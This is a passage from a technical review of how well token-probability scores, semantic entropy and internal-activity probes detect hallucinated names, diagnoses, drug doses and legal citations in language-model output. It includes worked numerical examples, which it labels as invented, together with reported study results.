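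Seventeen open-weight models read the biographies and assigned a probability to every token. The researchers calculated five uncertainty scores for each token and averaged them over each entity. The AUROCs show how well these averages separated invented entities from correct ones:

| Token score, averaged over the entity | AUROC, Llama 3 8B | Range over 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log probability | 0.568 | 0.541–0.619 |
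| Token entropy | 0.571 | 0.543–0.656 |
| Share of alternatives that keep the meaning (CCP) | 0.565 | 0.555–0.571 |
| Log probability weighted by relevance (SAR) | 0.672 | 0.653–0.705 |
| Keywords only, with doubt carried forward (Focus) | 0.784 | 0.744–0.785 |

The average negative log probability ranks entities exactly as length-normalised probability does, so the first row shows that this common score did little better than guessing. At its best threshold with Llama 3 8B, it flagged 74 percent of the invented entities, but only 18 percent of the entities it flagged were invented, compared with 15 percent if it had flagged everything.

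Focus has a large lead partly because the dataset counts ordinary words such as "he" and "on" as correct entities. Focus ignores most of these words, which raises its AUROC without helping it distinguish true names from false ones. It often flagged correct names, including the film title "A Bronx Tale".

SAR had trouble with multi-word names. It weights a token by how much removing it changes the sentence's meaning, but removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes it. Each half therefore gets a low weight, and so does the whole name. This problem would remain even if the similarity model could recognize every name, so it is separate from the model's poor coverage of chemistry, which concerns Liu and colleagues.

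The low AUROC of the simple averages doesn't prove that dilution caused it. None of the 17 models wrote the biographies, and they can assign a correct but obscure birthplace as low a probability as an invented one. Errors also tend to come late in a sentence, as the models become more confident. The share of invented words rose from 9 percent in the first six words to 36 percent in the last six. Yeh and colleagues analysed positions within sentences but not within entities, so their results can't show whether the later tokens of a name are less informative than the first.

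### The first token of a false phrase

Snel and Oh examined that question in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025). They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written responses in which annotators marked the false or unsupported phrases. They calculated the uncertainty of every token for three versions of Llama 2 and for Mistral 7B, then tested how well it separated tokens in the marked phrases from other tokens.

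Entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8 on the first token of a false phrase, but no score did much better than 0.5 on the later tokens. The median false phrase had between six and eight tokens, depending on the model, so an average over the phrase would consist mostly of scores that are almost useless for telling whether it is true, as the dilution argument assumes for multi-token terms.

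The 0.8 probably overstates how well a first token separates false phrases from true ones. The comparison tokens included function words and word endings, which are easy to predict, whereas the beginning of a phrase is often uncertain even when the phrase is correct. It would be fairer to compare the first tokens of false phrases with those of true ones. The result also varied widely between responses, and many of the phrases were longer statements rather than names.

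For short answers, the first token's probabilities can give a good confidence score by themselves. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, calculated the entropy of the 100 most probable tokens at the start of an answer and rescaled it so that 1 means complete certainty. They tested this score with three models on PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions whose answers are often names. The score's average AUROC was 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA. Grouping ten further answers by meaning and measuring their agreement gave 0.839 and 0.748, and required about eleven times as much generation. They didn't calculate an average over all the answer's tokens, so their test doesn't show how much worse an average would have done.

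### Long answers without averaging

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had models write long answers full of names, dates and references. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web to decide which of these details were real. The researchers scored each detail by its most uncertain token rather than averaging over all its tokens. In one set of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the details had a median length of five tokens.

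The researchers compared these scores with probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to estimate whether a token belongs to an invented detail. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while a LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's layers. LongFact contains prompts for facts on many topics. The researchers did not train the probes on HealthBench, which contains medical questions.

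| Score | LongFact, Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench, Llama 3.1 8B | LongFact, Llama 3.3 70B | HealthBench, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.760 | 0.651 | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.742 | 0.665 | 0.712 | 0.647 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.654 | 0.714 | 0.604 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.906 |

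(Obeso and colleagues call the first score perplexity, which gives single tokens the same ranking.)

The lowest token probability did better here than the averages on HalluEntity, but the texts, labels and models were different, so avoiding the average may not explain the improvement. The HealthBench results are more informative, because token probabilities reached only about 0.65 even without averaging, and easy tokens can't explain this remaining weakness.

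The probes did much better on the same answers. With false alarms on 10 percent of the real details in the 70B model's LongFact answers, the LoRA probe caught 72 percent of the invented details, while the lowest token probability caught 30 percent. However, the labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels, and when the researchers planted false details in other texts, the labelling process missed about a fifth of them. The probes were also trained on labels from the same process, so they may have learned some of its biases.

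Token scores seemed far better on TriviaQA in a test by Obeso and colleagues, where the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.938 with Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or never, which removed many borderline cases. Gabriel and Wang did not filter questions this way and got 0.794 with the same model, using entropy at the first token. The filtering probably accounts for much of the difference.

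### Legal citations, drug names and gene names

No one seems to have separately measured how well token probabilities detect false legal citations. Obeso and colleagues included questions about famous court cases and requests for academic references in a larger set of prompts. Using the lowest token probability as the score gave AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.731 on that set with the two Llama models, but these figures also cover biographies and many other topics.

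Research on false citations suggests why case names would be difficult for token-probability scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model with a reward that encouraged citations. A program then found 12 case names in a sample of the model's answers, and all of them passed a check of their form. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which differs from the real case Bowers v. Hardwick only near the end, so a model could assign high probabilities to the opening tokens and still write the wrong case. Another name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, which suggests that the model had memorised it. A memorised name could have high token probabilities whether or not the case exists.

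*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) includes an even harder kind of error in its benchmark. It takes a real citation and replaces either the case name or the reference that tells a reader where to find the case, using one from another real case. Both halves of the citation are genuine but the combination is false, so a score that reflects how familiar each half looks would miss the error.

The available studies on drug names don't test token scores against correctness. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, translated Japanese drug-safety reports into English and used token entropy to mark uncertain words and parts of words. They regard a wrong drug as an error that must never happen, and they relied on a dictionary program rather than entropy to catch it. The program looked up drug names and raised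 an alarm if a name appeared in only one of the two texts. It can't recognise a slightly misspelt name, so the two safeguards may complement each other.

Mo and colleagues found that the ending of a drug's name can strongly influence what a model infers about the drug, though they did not study the probabilities of the name's own tokens. In a multiple-choice test of 653 real drugs, Qwen2.5 identified 206 mainly from the ending and 157 from the name as a whole. Models also sometimes confused the properties of drugs that share an ending.

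None of these studies reports results for gene names. Some gene names would make a useful test because they differ by only one character, as BRCA1 and BRCA2 do.

### Terms whose later tokens carry facts

Surnames, diagnoses and chemical names all contain tokens that only complete a spelling, but the uncertain choice can come earlier or later in the name. When a model writes "Ramos Mejia", the first token may determine the town. "Neuropathy" and "nephropathy" first differ at the second token under the Jina tokenizer. "Potassium ferricyanide" and "potassium ferrocyanide" first differ later, after "potassium", which begins the names of many compounds.

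Obeso and colleagues give "born in 2002" as an example of a phrase in which only the last token, "02", may be wrong. Suppose a model writes a false town and a false year with these invented probabilities:

| Phrase | Token probabilities | First token | Mean | Length-normalised | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False town | 0.10, 0.95, 1, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| False year | 0.90, 1, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

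The averages and the lowest probability don't depend on token order, so they are the same for both phrases. A first-token score would catch the false town but miss the false year.

Position numbers in chemical names cause the same difficulty. The names 1,2-dichlorobenzene and 1,4-dichlorobenzene differ by only one digit but refer to different compounds. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a reasoning model was right on only about 20 percent of questions that required numbering the fused rings of naphthalene and quinoline.

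An academic reference can contain several such choices. According to the research reviewed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models get the title right more often than any other part of a real reference. They make more mistakes in the volume and page numbers, and the most in the DOI, a code that identifies the article. If six of a reference's ten tokens are uncertain numbers with an average probability of 0.30, and the rest are certain, the mean is 0.58. A ten-token name with one uncertain token at 0.30 has a mean of 0.93. Dilution is therefore weaker when many of the later tokens carry separate facts.

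A later token can also state a fact that earlier tokens have already determined. In the ChemAU example, the model wrote "potassium ferricyanide" and then gave the formula K₃[Fe(CN)₆]. That formula is correct for ferricyanide, but the question was about ferrocyanide, K₄[Fe(CN)₆]. A high probability for the "3" would show only that the formula matches the name already written.

A model usually has to choose the dose separately from the drug name, since the same drug comes in several strengths. Suppose a model writes "amoxicillin 500 mg" in six tokens, four of them for the drug. It gives the number a probability of 0.30 and every other token 0.98. The mean for the whole phrase is 0.87, and a reader can't tell from it whether the drug or the dose is in doubt. Scoring them separately gives 0.98 for the drug and 0.30 for the number, so a pharmacist would know to check the dose.

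## Scoring whole terms and weighting tokens

Scoring a drug and its dose separately is useful because each score then describes one choice. Several fixes apply the same idea to token probabilities in general. Some combine the tokens of a word or term into one score, while others keep every token but give more weight to those that carry the meaning. Combining the tokens removes the dilution within a term by construction, but the measured gains are small. The evidence for weighting is mixed, and the best-known method has a flaw that shows up with medical terms.

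### From tokens to words and terms

Suppose the tokens in the five-token example, with their probabilities, are "Ant" (0.20), "ich" (0.95), "olin" (0.98), "ergic" (0.99) and "toxicity" (0.90). Software can group tokens into words by starting a new word at each token that begins with a space. The first four tokens then form "Anticholinergic", with a product of 0.184, and "toxicity" stays at 0.90.

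| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean over the five tokens | 0.80 |
| Mean over the two words, using each word's product | 0.54 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.20 |
| Product over the whole term | 0.17 |

Grouping tokens by word only partly fixes the problem, because "toxicity" still has half the weight in the mean. The tokens have to be grouped by whole term. Averaged by word, a four-word name with a doubtful first word at 0.20 and three certain words after it would be back at 0.80.

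Averaging over terms instead of tokens barely changes the score for a full sentence. In the 20-token answer with fifteen other tokens at 0.98, treating the diagnosis as one unit lowers the mean only from 0.936 to 0.929. Leaving out the ordinary words helps much more. If the answer names two symptoms with whole-term probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 as well as the diagnosis, the mean over the three terms is 0.67. This mean no longer depends on how many tokens each term has, but the symptoms' high scores still make much of the doubt about the diagnosis less visible, so a clinician who wants to check the diagnosis needs a separate score for it.

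The product and the lowest probability are close in this example because the term contains only one real choice. When there are two, they can rank terms differently. In the earlier case of the confused patient, anticholinergic toxicity had a whole-term probability of 0.25, the product of 0.60 for "Ant" and about 0.42 for the choice after it. If all the other tokens are certain, its lowest token probability is 0.42, which puts it ahead of serotonin syndrome at 0.40. The product ranks the two correctly. However, harmless variation in wording affects the lowest probability less. An extra "due to" with a probability of 0.50 would halve the product of the five-token term and leave the minimum at 0.20.

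Direct comparisons slightly favour the product over averaging. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, had seven models write biographies of famous people, used GPT-4 to split the texts into single claims, and compared the claims with Wikipedia. The product of the probabilities in a claim had a higher AUROC than perplexity in all eight combinations of model and language, but the differences were only 0.01 to 0.05 and mostly within the margin of error.

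Ielanskyi and colleagues found a larger gap on question-answering datasets. The product of the token probabilities in the model's most probable answer was among the three best methods in 37.5 percent of cases, versus 12.5 percent each for perplexity and the lowest token probability. Answer length alone also did well on those datasets, so the product may have done better partly because it gives long answers lower scores.

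### The highest perplexity in a word

In *Ask a Local*, Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025) argue for scoring each word by the perplexity of its least probable token. They needed a rule that works across tokenizers because their method compares several small models, most of them monolingual. They expect a model trained on Spanish to assign higher perplexity to a false statement about a Spanish king than the other models do.

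They reject the average because of dilution, which would lower a word's score if the tokenizer split the word into more tokens. The four tokens of "Anticholinergic" have perplexities of 5.00, 1.05, 1.02 and 1.01, which average 2.02. A model that has the word as a single token with a probability of 0.20 would give it a perplexity of 5.00. With the highest token perplexity as the score, the word gets 5.00 from both models.

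The researchers compared the passages their system marked as false with those human annotators had marked, in answers from 38 models in 14 languages. They measured overlap by dividing the amount of text both had marked by the amount either had marked. The overlap averaged 0.31, ranging from 0.13 for Mandarin to 0.42 for Italian. Marking every word would have scored about the same on average, while other systems reached about 0.6. The system's scores did correlate weakly with the annotators' judgements, which marking every word would not achieve.

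The annotations may partly explain the low scores. One answer had a swimmer's name, her medal and the Olympic Games all wrong, and annotators could reasonably mark any of these or the entire sentence. Creo and colleagues also didn't run their system with the average in place of the maximum, so their low scores are weak evidence for or against the grouping rule. The argument for the rule is still based on arithmetic.

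### Finding the terms

Spaces show where words begin, but not where a multi-word term begins and ends. The easiest solution is to have the model write the diagnosis on a separate line. In free text, a second model has to find the terms, and it makes its own mistakes.

Danu and colleagues trained cardiology models to label medical terms and measured their accuracy with F1, which combines the share of marked terms that are right with the share of real terms found, on a scale from 0 to 1. When both ends of a term had to match exactly, F1 was 0.83 to 0.90 for medications but only 0.62 to 0.74 for diseases. Accepting any overlap raised F1 by 0.10 to 0.23 for diseases, symptoms and procedures, and by at most 0.07 for medications. The models therefore found drug names quite reliably but were much less accurate at marking where disease names start and end.

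A labelling mistake at the start of a name does the most harm, because the low-probability tokens are often there. If the labelling model marks only "toxicity" in the five-token example, both the product and the lowest probability rise to 0.90. If it marks only "Anticholinergic", the product is 0.18 and the lowest probability is 0.20, so the mistake is harmless. If it includes two extra words with probabilities of 0.50 each, the product falls to 0.04 and causes a false alarm, but the lowest probability stays at 0.20.

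Using a large language model to extract claims can leave some claims without a score. GPT-4 sometimes used words that weren't in the original text or gave no usable reply, so Fadeeva and colleagues couldn't match about 5 percent of one model's claims to any tokens and left them out. A clinic would have to decide what to do with such claims.

Danu and colleagues also combined several token values into one decision. Their labelling model gives each token a confidence that it belongs to, say, a disease name. The software accepts a term only if the median confidence of its tokens is at least 0.65 and the lowest is above 0.10. They set both limits as defaults and didn't tune them.

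Applied to generated text, this rule would accept the doubtful diagnosis, whose median is 0.95 and whose lowest value is 0.20, but reject a one-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.20. A median can therefore favour split terms, as a mean does. The rule makes more sense for labelling, where every token's confidence concerns the same question of whether the passage names a disease. In a generated term, only one or two tokens reflect the choice of diagnosis, so rejecting doubtful terms would depend almost entirely on the lower limit, which would need to be well above 0.20.

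### Weighting tokens by their meaning

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, give the example of a model that is asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". The word "density" answers the question, but the token "of" can contribute most of the uncertainty. Their method, TokenSAR, weights each token by how much the meaning changes without it.

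The software removes one token from the answer. A second model then compares the question and full answer with the question and shortened answer, and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. The token's relevance is 1 minus this similarity. After repeating this for every token, the software divides each relevance by the total, so that the weights add up to 1:

rᵢ = 1 − similarity(full answer, answer without token i)

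wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₙ)

TokenSAR = −(w₁ log p₁ + … + wₙ log pₙ)

Higher TokenSAR values mean more uncertainty, and exp(−TokenSAR) converts them to a score between 0 and 1. With equal weights, this score is the length-normalised probability, which is 0.698 in the five-token example. The next table shows two other weightings, based on invented similarities.

| Token | Probability | Similarity without it, case A | Weight, case A | Similarity without it, case B | Weight, case B |
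|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| ich | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| olin | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| ergic | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| toxicity | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In case A, where removing "Ant" changes the meaning most, the score drops to 0.34. In case B, the word "toxicity" has half the weight and the score is 0.72, slightly worse than with no weighting. Because the weights add up to 1, the score cannot fall below the lowest token probability, so TokenSAR can at best match the 0.20 that the lowest-probability rule gives without a second model.

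Removing a token is a reasonable test for a word such as "of", but an odd one for a fragment of a word. Without "Ant", the diagnosis reads "icholinergic toxicity". That is one letter away from "cholinergic toxicity", a poisoning with roughly the opposite effect on the body. Under the Jina tokenizer, "nephropathy" without its "ph" becomes "neropathy", one letter short of "neuropathy". The similarity model then has to rate a text containing a non-word, which its own tokenizer may split differently. The rating depends on how the model handles misspellings, so the doubtful token gets extra weight only by chance. A model that handles misspellings well may match the non-word to the original word and give every fragment a low relevance.

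The published results show little benefit from the weights. Duan and colleagues tested four models on two sets of general questions, using five sampled answers per question. TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678. Entropy over the sampled answers scored 0.675, or 0.644 when divided by length, so the weights mainly made up for the loss from dividing by length. A fuller version, which also compares the answers with one another, reached 0.724. They tested only this version on medical exam questions, so those results don't isolate the effect of the token weights.

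Ren and colleagues tested TokenSAR by itself on diagnoses. Its correlation with accuracy on DDXPlus was 0.515, compared with 0.508 for plain perplexity. On MediTOD its correlation was 0.382, slightly lower than perplexity's, and on MedQA it was 0.981, practically equal to perplexity's. Each correlation is based on only six points, so these differences don't mean much. They are not evidence that the weights solved the problem that long medical terms cause.

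Ielanskyi and colleagues concluded that weighting tokens by meaning was counterproductive in most of their tests. TokenSAR, which uses such weighting, ranked among the three best methods in 6 percent of cases. When they judged answers in the way that most favored each method, TokenSAR stayed at 6 percent, while scoring by the lowest token probability rose from 12.5 to 50 percent. In the comparison on invented details in biographies, relevance weighting beat plain log probabilities, but both were far from reliable.

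### Weighting whole words

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Sequence Entropy*, objected that TokenSAR gives the tokens of a single word separate weights. Their method removes the whole word, measures how much the meaning changes, and gives all the word's tokens the same relevance. They measure the change with both a similarity model and a model that estimates whether one text implies the other, and keep the lower rating. Neither model had medical training, and the researchers worried that both might rate almost any two medical answers as nearly identical.

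Removing "Anticholinergic" leaves "toxicity", which is a real word, so the comparison makes sense again. But equal relevance within a word doesn't by itself prevent dilution. Suppose both words of the diagnosis are equally relevant. If the weights sum to 1 across the two words, the score is the geometric mean of 0.184 and 0.90, or 0.41. If they sum to 1 across the five tokens, each token has a weight of 0.20 and the score is 0.698 again. Multi-word names remain a problem either way, because the rest of the name can make up for a missing word, which lowers that word's relevance.

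Wang and colleagues tested their method on five sets of open-ended medical questions, using seven older models with about 7 billion parameters each. On MedQA, its AUROC was about 0.03 higher than the full version of Duan and colleagues' method. Choosing the least uncertain of several answers also raised one model's accuracy on COVID-19 questions by about 6 percentage points. But the method compares whole answers as well as words, so the gain may not come from treating words as units.

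### Ignoring harmless alternatives

A token can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three. A model may be unsure what kind of fact to state next, such as a person's graduation year or field of study. It may be unsure which word to use for the same thing, such as "art" or "painting". Or it may be unsure of the fact itself, such as whether the person studied painting or acting. Only the last should lower a confidence score, and their claim-conditioned probability tries to isolate it:

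score of a word = P(alternatives with the same meaning) / P(alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

The software takes the ten most probable alternatives at each word. If an alternative has several tokens, the language model completes the word so that the software compares whole words. A separate entailment model, which classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, sorts the alternatives. The software excludes those that do neither from the calculation.

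Suppose a model has written "The rash is" and gives the next word a probability of 0.25 for "urticaria", 0.20 for "hives", 0.15 for "eczema" and 0.30 for "itchy". If it writes "urticaria", then "hives" counts as the same meaning, since it is the everyday name for the condition, and "eczema" counts as a contradiction. "Itchy" is left out because it is a different kind of statement. The score divides the probability of the words with the same meaning (0.45) by the total for those words and the contradicting one (0.60). The result is 0.75, three times the plain probability of "urticaria". This method accounts for one-word synonyms, which the whole-term probability can't do.

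The five-token diagnosis still scores low. If eight other openings, each with probability 0.10, lead to diagnoses that contradict it, "Anticholinergic" scores 0.184 / 0.984, or 0.19. If the only alternative to "toxicity" is "syndrome", which means practically the same here, "toxicity" scores 1. The method multiplies the scores of the words in a claim, so the whole diagnosis scores 0.19.

Medical text raises a problem that is mostly absent from biographies. A person has only one date of birth, so two dates contradict each other, but a patient can have pneumonia and asthma at once. "The patient has asthma" doesn't contradict "The patient has pneumonia", and an entailment model that judges this correctly will drop asthma from the calculation. If all the alternatives drop out, pneumonia scores 1 even if its probability was only 0.30. A sentence that names a single cause, such as "The main cause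 of the symptoms is pneumonia", would make the alternatives incompatible. Fadeeva and colleagues caution that the entailment model needs more testing in other fields, and that phrases may be better units than words.

On English biographies, claim-conditioned probability had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71 with four models, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product. On 100 hand-checked claims from one of the models, it reached 0.78 against 0.67. It added 3 to 8 percent to the running time, excluding claim extraction. Taking the lowest or average word score instead of the product made the results only slightly worse, so the advantage came mostly from sorting the alternatives rather than from the rule for combining words.

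The method also had the highest correlation with accuracy on DDXPlus, 0.848, of the ten token-level scores that Ren and colleagues tested. Its correlation was 0.585 on MediTOD and 0.958 on MedQA. The standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.98 for the DDXPlus figure, so the method may not be better than the others.

The same idea did no better than plain log probabilities on the ChatGPT biographies, but that test averaged the scores instead of multiplying them and used models that hadn't written the text. Fadeeva and colleagues had warned against using such models, because a model that only reads a text might have written something quite different. A fair test on diagnoses would use the model's own answers and need an interface that returns alternatives. Using five alternatives instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02.

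### Are the selected probabilities needed at all?

Confidence methods for models that reason before answering often select the important tokens from the reasoning and multiply their probabilities. One of them, UQAC, starts at the final answer and traces back through the network's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this approach works because of the selected tokens' probabilities.

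They kept UQAC's selection and replaced every selected probability with the average over the whole response. In another version, they used one constant for all of a model's responses to a set of questions. Both replacements generally improved calibration. With a constant, the score depends only on the number of selected tokens. A constant of 0.95, for example, gives a score of 0.60 for ten selected tokens and 0.21 for thirty. Much of the benefit credited to the probabilities may therefore have come from the number of tokens.

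This led to a score that counts the tokens at which two models' predictions differ strongly when both process the same reasoning. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. Across four sets of mathematics problems and eight models, the score's average calibration error was 13.0 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for length-normalised probability, 42.4 percent for mean token probability and 30.8 percent for UQAC.

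For one model, the mean token probability had a calibration error of about 45 percent both on problems where the model was right 76 percent of the time and on problems where it was right 9 percent of the time. A score that stays close to 1 should have a far larger error on the harder problems, so Li and colleagues probably balanced right and wrong answers before measuring. Balancing favours any score that spreads over the whole range. The figures also measure only calibration, not how well the score ranks answers. Still, the count seems informative, because accuracy fell almost steadily as the count rose.

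The counting method can use two outside models, so it also works when a company doesn't return token probabilities. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its calibration error was 14 to 16 percent, compared with 32 to 40 percent for the model's stated confidence. All the tests used mathematics. Two models have far fewer chances to disagree in a five-token diagnosis than in a long chain of reasoning, so the method would have to score the reasoning that leads to a diagnosis, not just the name.

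### What a larger medical vocabulary would change

Developers could also prevent the splitting by giving medical words their own vocabulary entries. If "anticholinergic toxicity" were a single token with a probability of 0.166, the mean, the product and the lowest probability would all be 0.166. If only "anticholinergic" had its own entry, the mean would be 0.54, the same as when software multiplies the token probabilities within each word. Grouping tokens by word can therefore give similar scores to a new vocabulary without retraining the model. The scores wouldn't match exactly, because models tend to give a string more probability when it is a single token.

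Unlike grouping, a larger vocabulary would put whole names, such as "neuropathy" and "nephropathy", in the list of alternatives at the first step, where "ne" appears now. Token entropy at that step would then reflect the choice between diagnoses, and a clinician could read them from the list.

Scores for the terms that remain split could become more misleading, though. Developers add the terms that occur often, so the names of rare diseases would still be split into five or ten tokens. A common diagnosis stored as one token with a probability of 0.20 would have a mean of 0.20. An equally doubtful rare diagnosis, with a first token at 0.20 and four more at 1.0, would have a mean of 0.84. Any threshold between those means would send only the common diagnosis for review.

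New vocabulary entries also wouldn't merge synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", and the other tokens in a long answer would still hide a doubtful diagnosis. They wouldn't make the model use the patient's information better either, a weakness it also showed when giving one-letter answers about sepsis.

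## Scores that do not average token probabilities

Easy tokens can't raise a confidence score that doesn't use their probabilities. Researchers have built such scores by comparing repeated answers to the same question, asking the model how sure it is, checking a diagnosis against medical literature, and training classifiers on the model's internal activity. These scores are mostly unaffected by how a term is split into tokens, but they fail in other ways, and most require more computation.

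### Agreement between repeated answers

The simplest alternative is the agreement score, the share of repeated answers that give the most common diagnosis. In the appendicitis example from Ren and colleagues, ten of the 15 answers named appendicitis, three named acute gastroenteritis and two named viral gastroenteritis. A diagnosis counts once per answer, however many tokens it has. If the software draws tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities, the share of answers that give a diagnosis estimates its whole-term probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. This works even when the interface doesn't return the token probabilities.

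Splitting can still matter if the software changes the temperature. At the temperature of 0.5 that Ren and colleagues used, the software squares each token's probability and rescales the results at every step. The next table applies this to the earlier confused patient, where three of the four diagnoses begin with "Ant". It assumes that the model chooses among those three in one further step.

| Diagnosis | Share at temperature 1 | Share at 0.5 | Share at 0.5 if every name were one token |
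|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin syndrome | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Anticholinergic toxicity | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Antidepressant overdose | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Antifreeze poisoning | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

At a temperature of 0.5, anticholinergic toxicity overtakes serotonin syndrome only because it shares its first token with two other diagnoses. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this problem.

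### Grouping answers by meaning

Exact counting treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy groups such answers first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and use a language model to check whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. Answers that imply each other form a group, and the score is the entropy over the groups:

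semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

The versions differ in how they calculate P(group). The standard version adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the distinct answers in each group, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. This brings dilution back. Suppose the ten answers contain only two diagnoses. One is a single token with a probability of 0.60, and it appears eight times. The other is the earlier five-token example, with a whole-term probability of 0.166 and a length-normalised probability of 0.698, and it appears twice.

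| How the groups get their probabilities | One-token diagnosis | Five-token diagnosis | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-term probabilities | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Length-normalised probabilities | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Counts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With length normalisation, the model seems almost evenly divided, and the less likely diagnosis comes out ahead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that length normalisation has little theoretical justification but has had some success in practice. Ren and colleagues' version uses the plain product, so predictable spelling does no harm, but optional extra words lower an answer's probability. The "discrete" version only counts answers, which removes both effects.

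Discarding the token probabilities seems to reduce performance only slightly. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, the standard version had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy without grouping, and Farquhar and colleagues report similar results for the discrete version. In the obstetrics and gynaecology study that Jones co-wrote, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), the standard version scored 0.76 and the discrete one 0.75. The gap was wider at a temperature of 0.2, with scores of 0.71 and 0.67, perhaps because counts carry less information when the answers hardly vary. Since the discrete version needs only text, it also works with closed models. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025)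 applies it to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, generating 15 answers to each question about a medical image and using the same model to group them.

Medical answers can be hard to group because one term may be broader than another. Viral gastroenteritis is a kind of gastroenteritis, but acute gastroenteritis can also be bacterial, so the implication holds in only one direction and the strict rule puts the two answers in separate groups. In the appendicitis example, the entropy is 0.86 with separate groups and would be 0.64 if they were merged. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the distinction would change the treatment. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues suggest that future methods should model such broader and narrower terms directly.

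Even imperfect groups can be informative. The 30 percent success rate that Penny-Dimri and colleagues reported for grouping reflects a strict test, in which every group needed its own meaning and could contain no other. When all ten answers fell into one group, specialists judged the answer right in 90 percent of cases. With two groups, the most common answer was right in only 11 percent. (The percentages fit 19 out of 21 questions and 2 out of 19, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

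Lists of possible diagnoses need a different calculation. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools the diagnoses from several runs, groups those that mean the same, and calculates a normalised entropy over the groups. But if five runs all return the same three diagnoses, each group contains a third of the pooled names, so the entropy is at its maximum even though the runs agree completely. Comparing whole lists instead of pooled names would avoid this.

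### When every answer repeats the same mistake

Agreement measures how strongly a model favours one answer over the others it might give. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever. Influenza, a cold and pneumonia are all plausible, but a model that overfits to common diseases may answer "flu" nearly every time. The agreement score is then close to 1. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't help because, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out, the semantic entropy of five identical wrong answers is 0.

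Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and say it isn't suited to consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the two kinds separately. They asked four models trivia and science questions, and sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They classed an error as repeated if all 15 answers meant the same as the original.

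| Score | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Classifier on internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's failure to separate these errors from right answers is almost automatic. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the answers agreed, so their entropy is near 0, and no right answer can score below 0. The frequency of such errors matters more. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from answer to answer, but the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If the same is true of newer models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of their errors.

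A second model could expose some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. A preference for common diseases may be harder to detect this way, since most models' training data probably contains more about influenza than about rarer causes of fever.

### Asking the model for a number

A model can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. How the tokenizer splits the diagnosis doesn't directly affect this number, and any model that returns text can provide it. Testoni and Calixto found that stated confidence tended to be more reliable in larger models, while semantic entropy worked well even in the smallest one.

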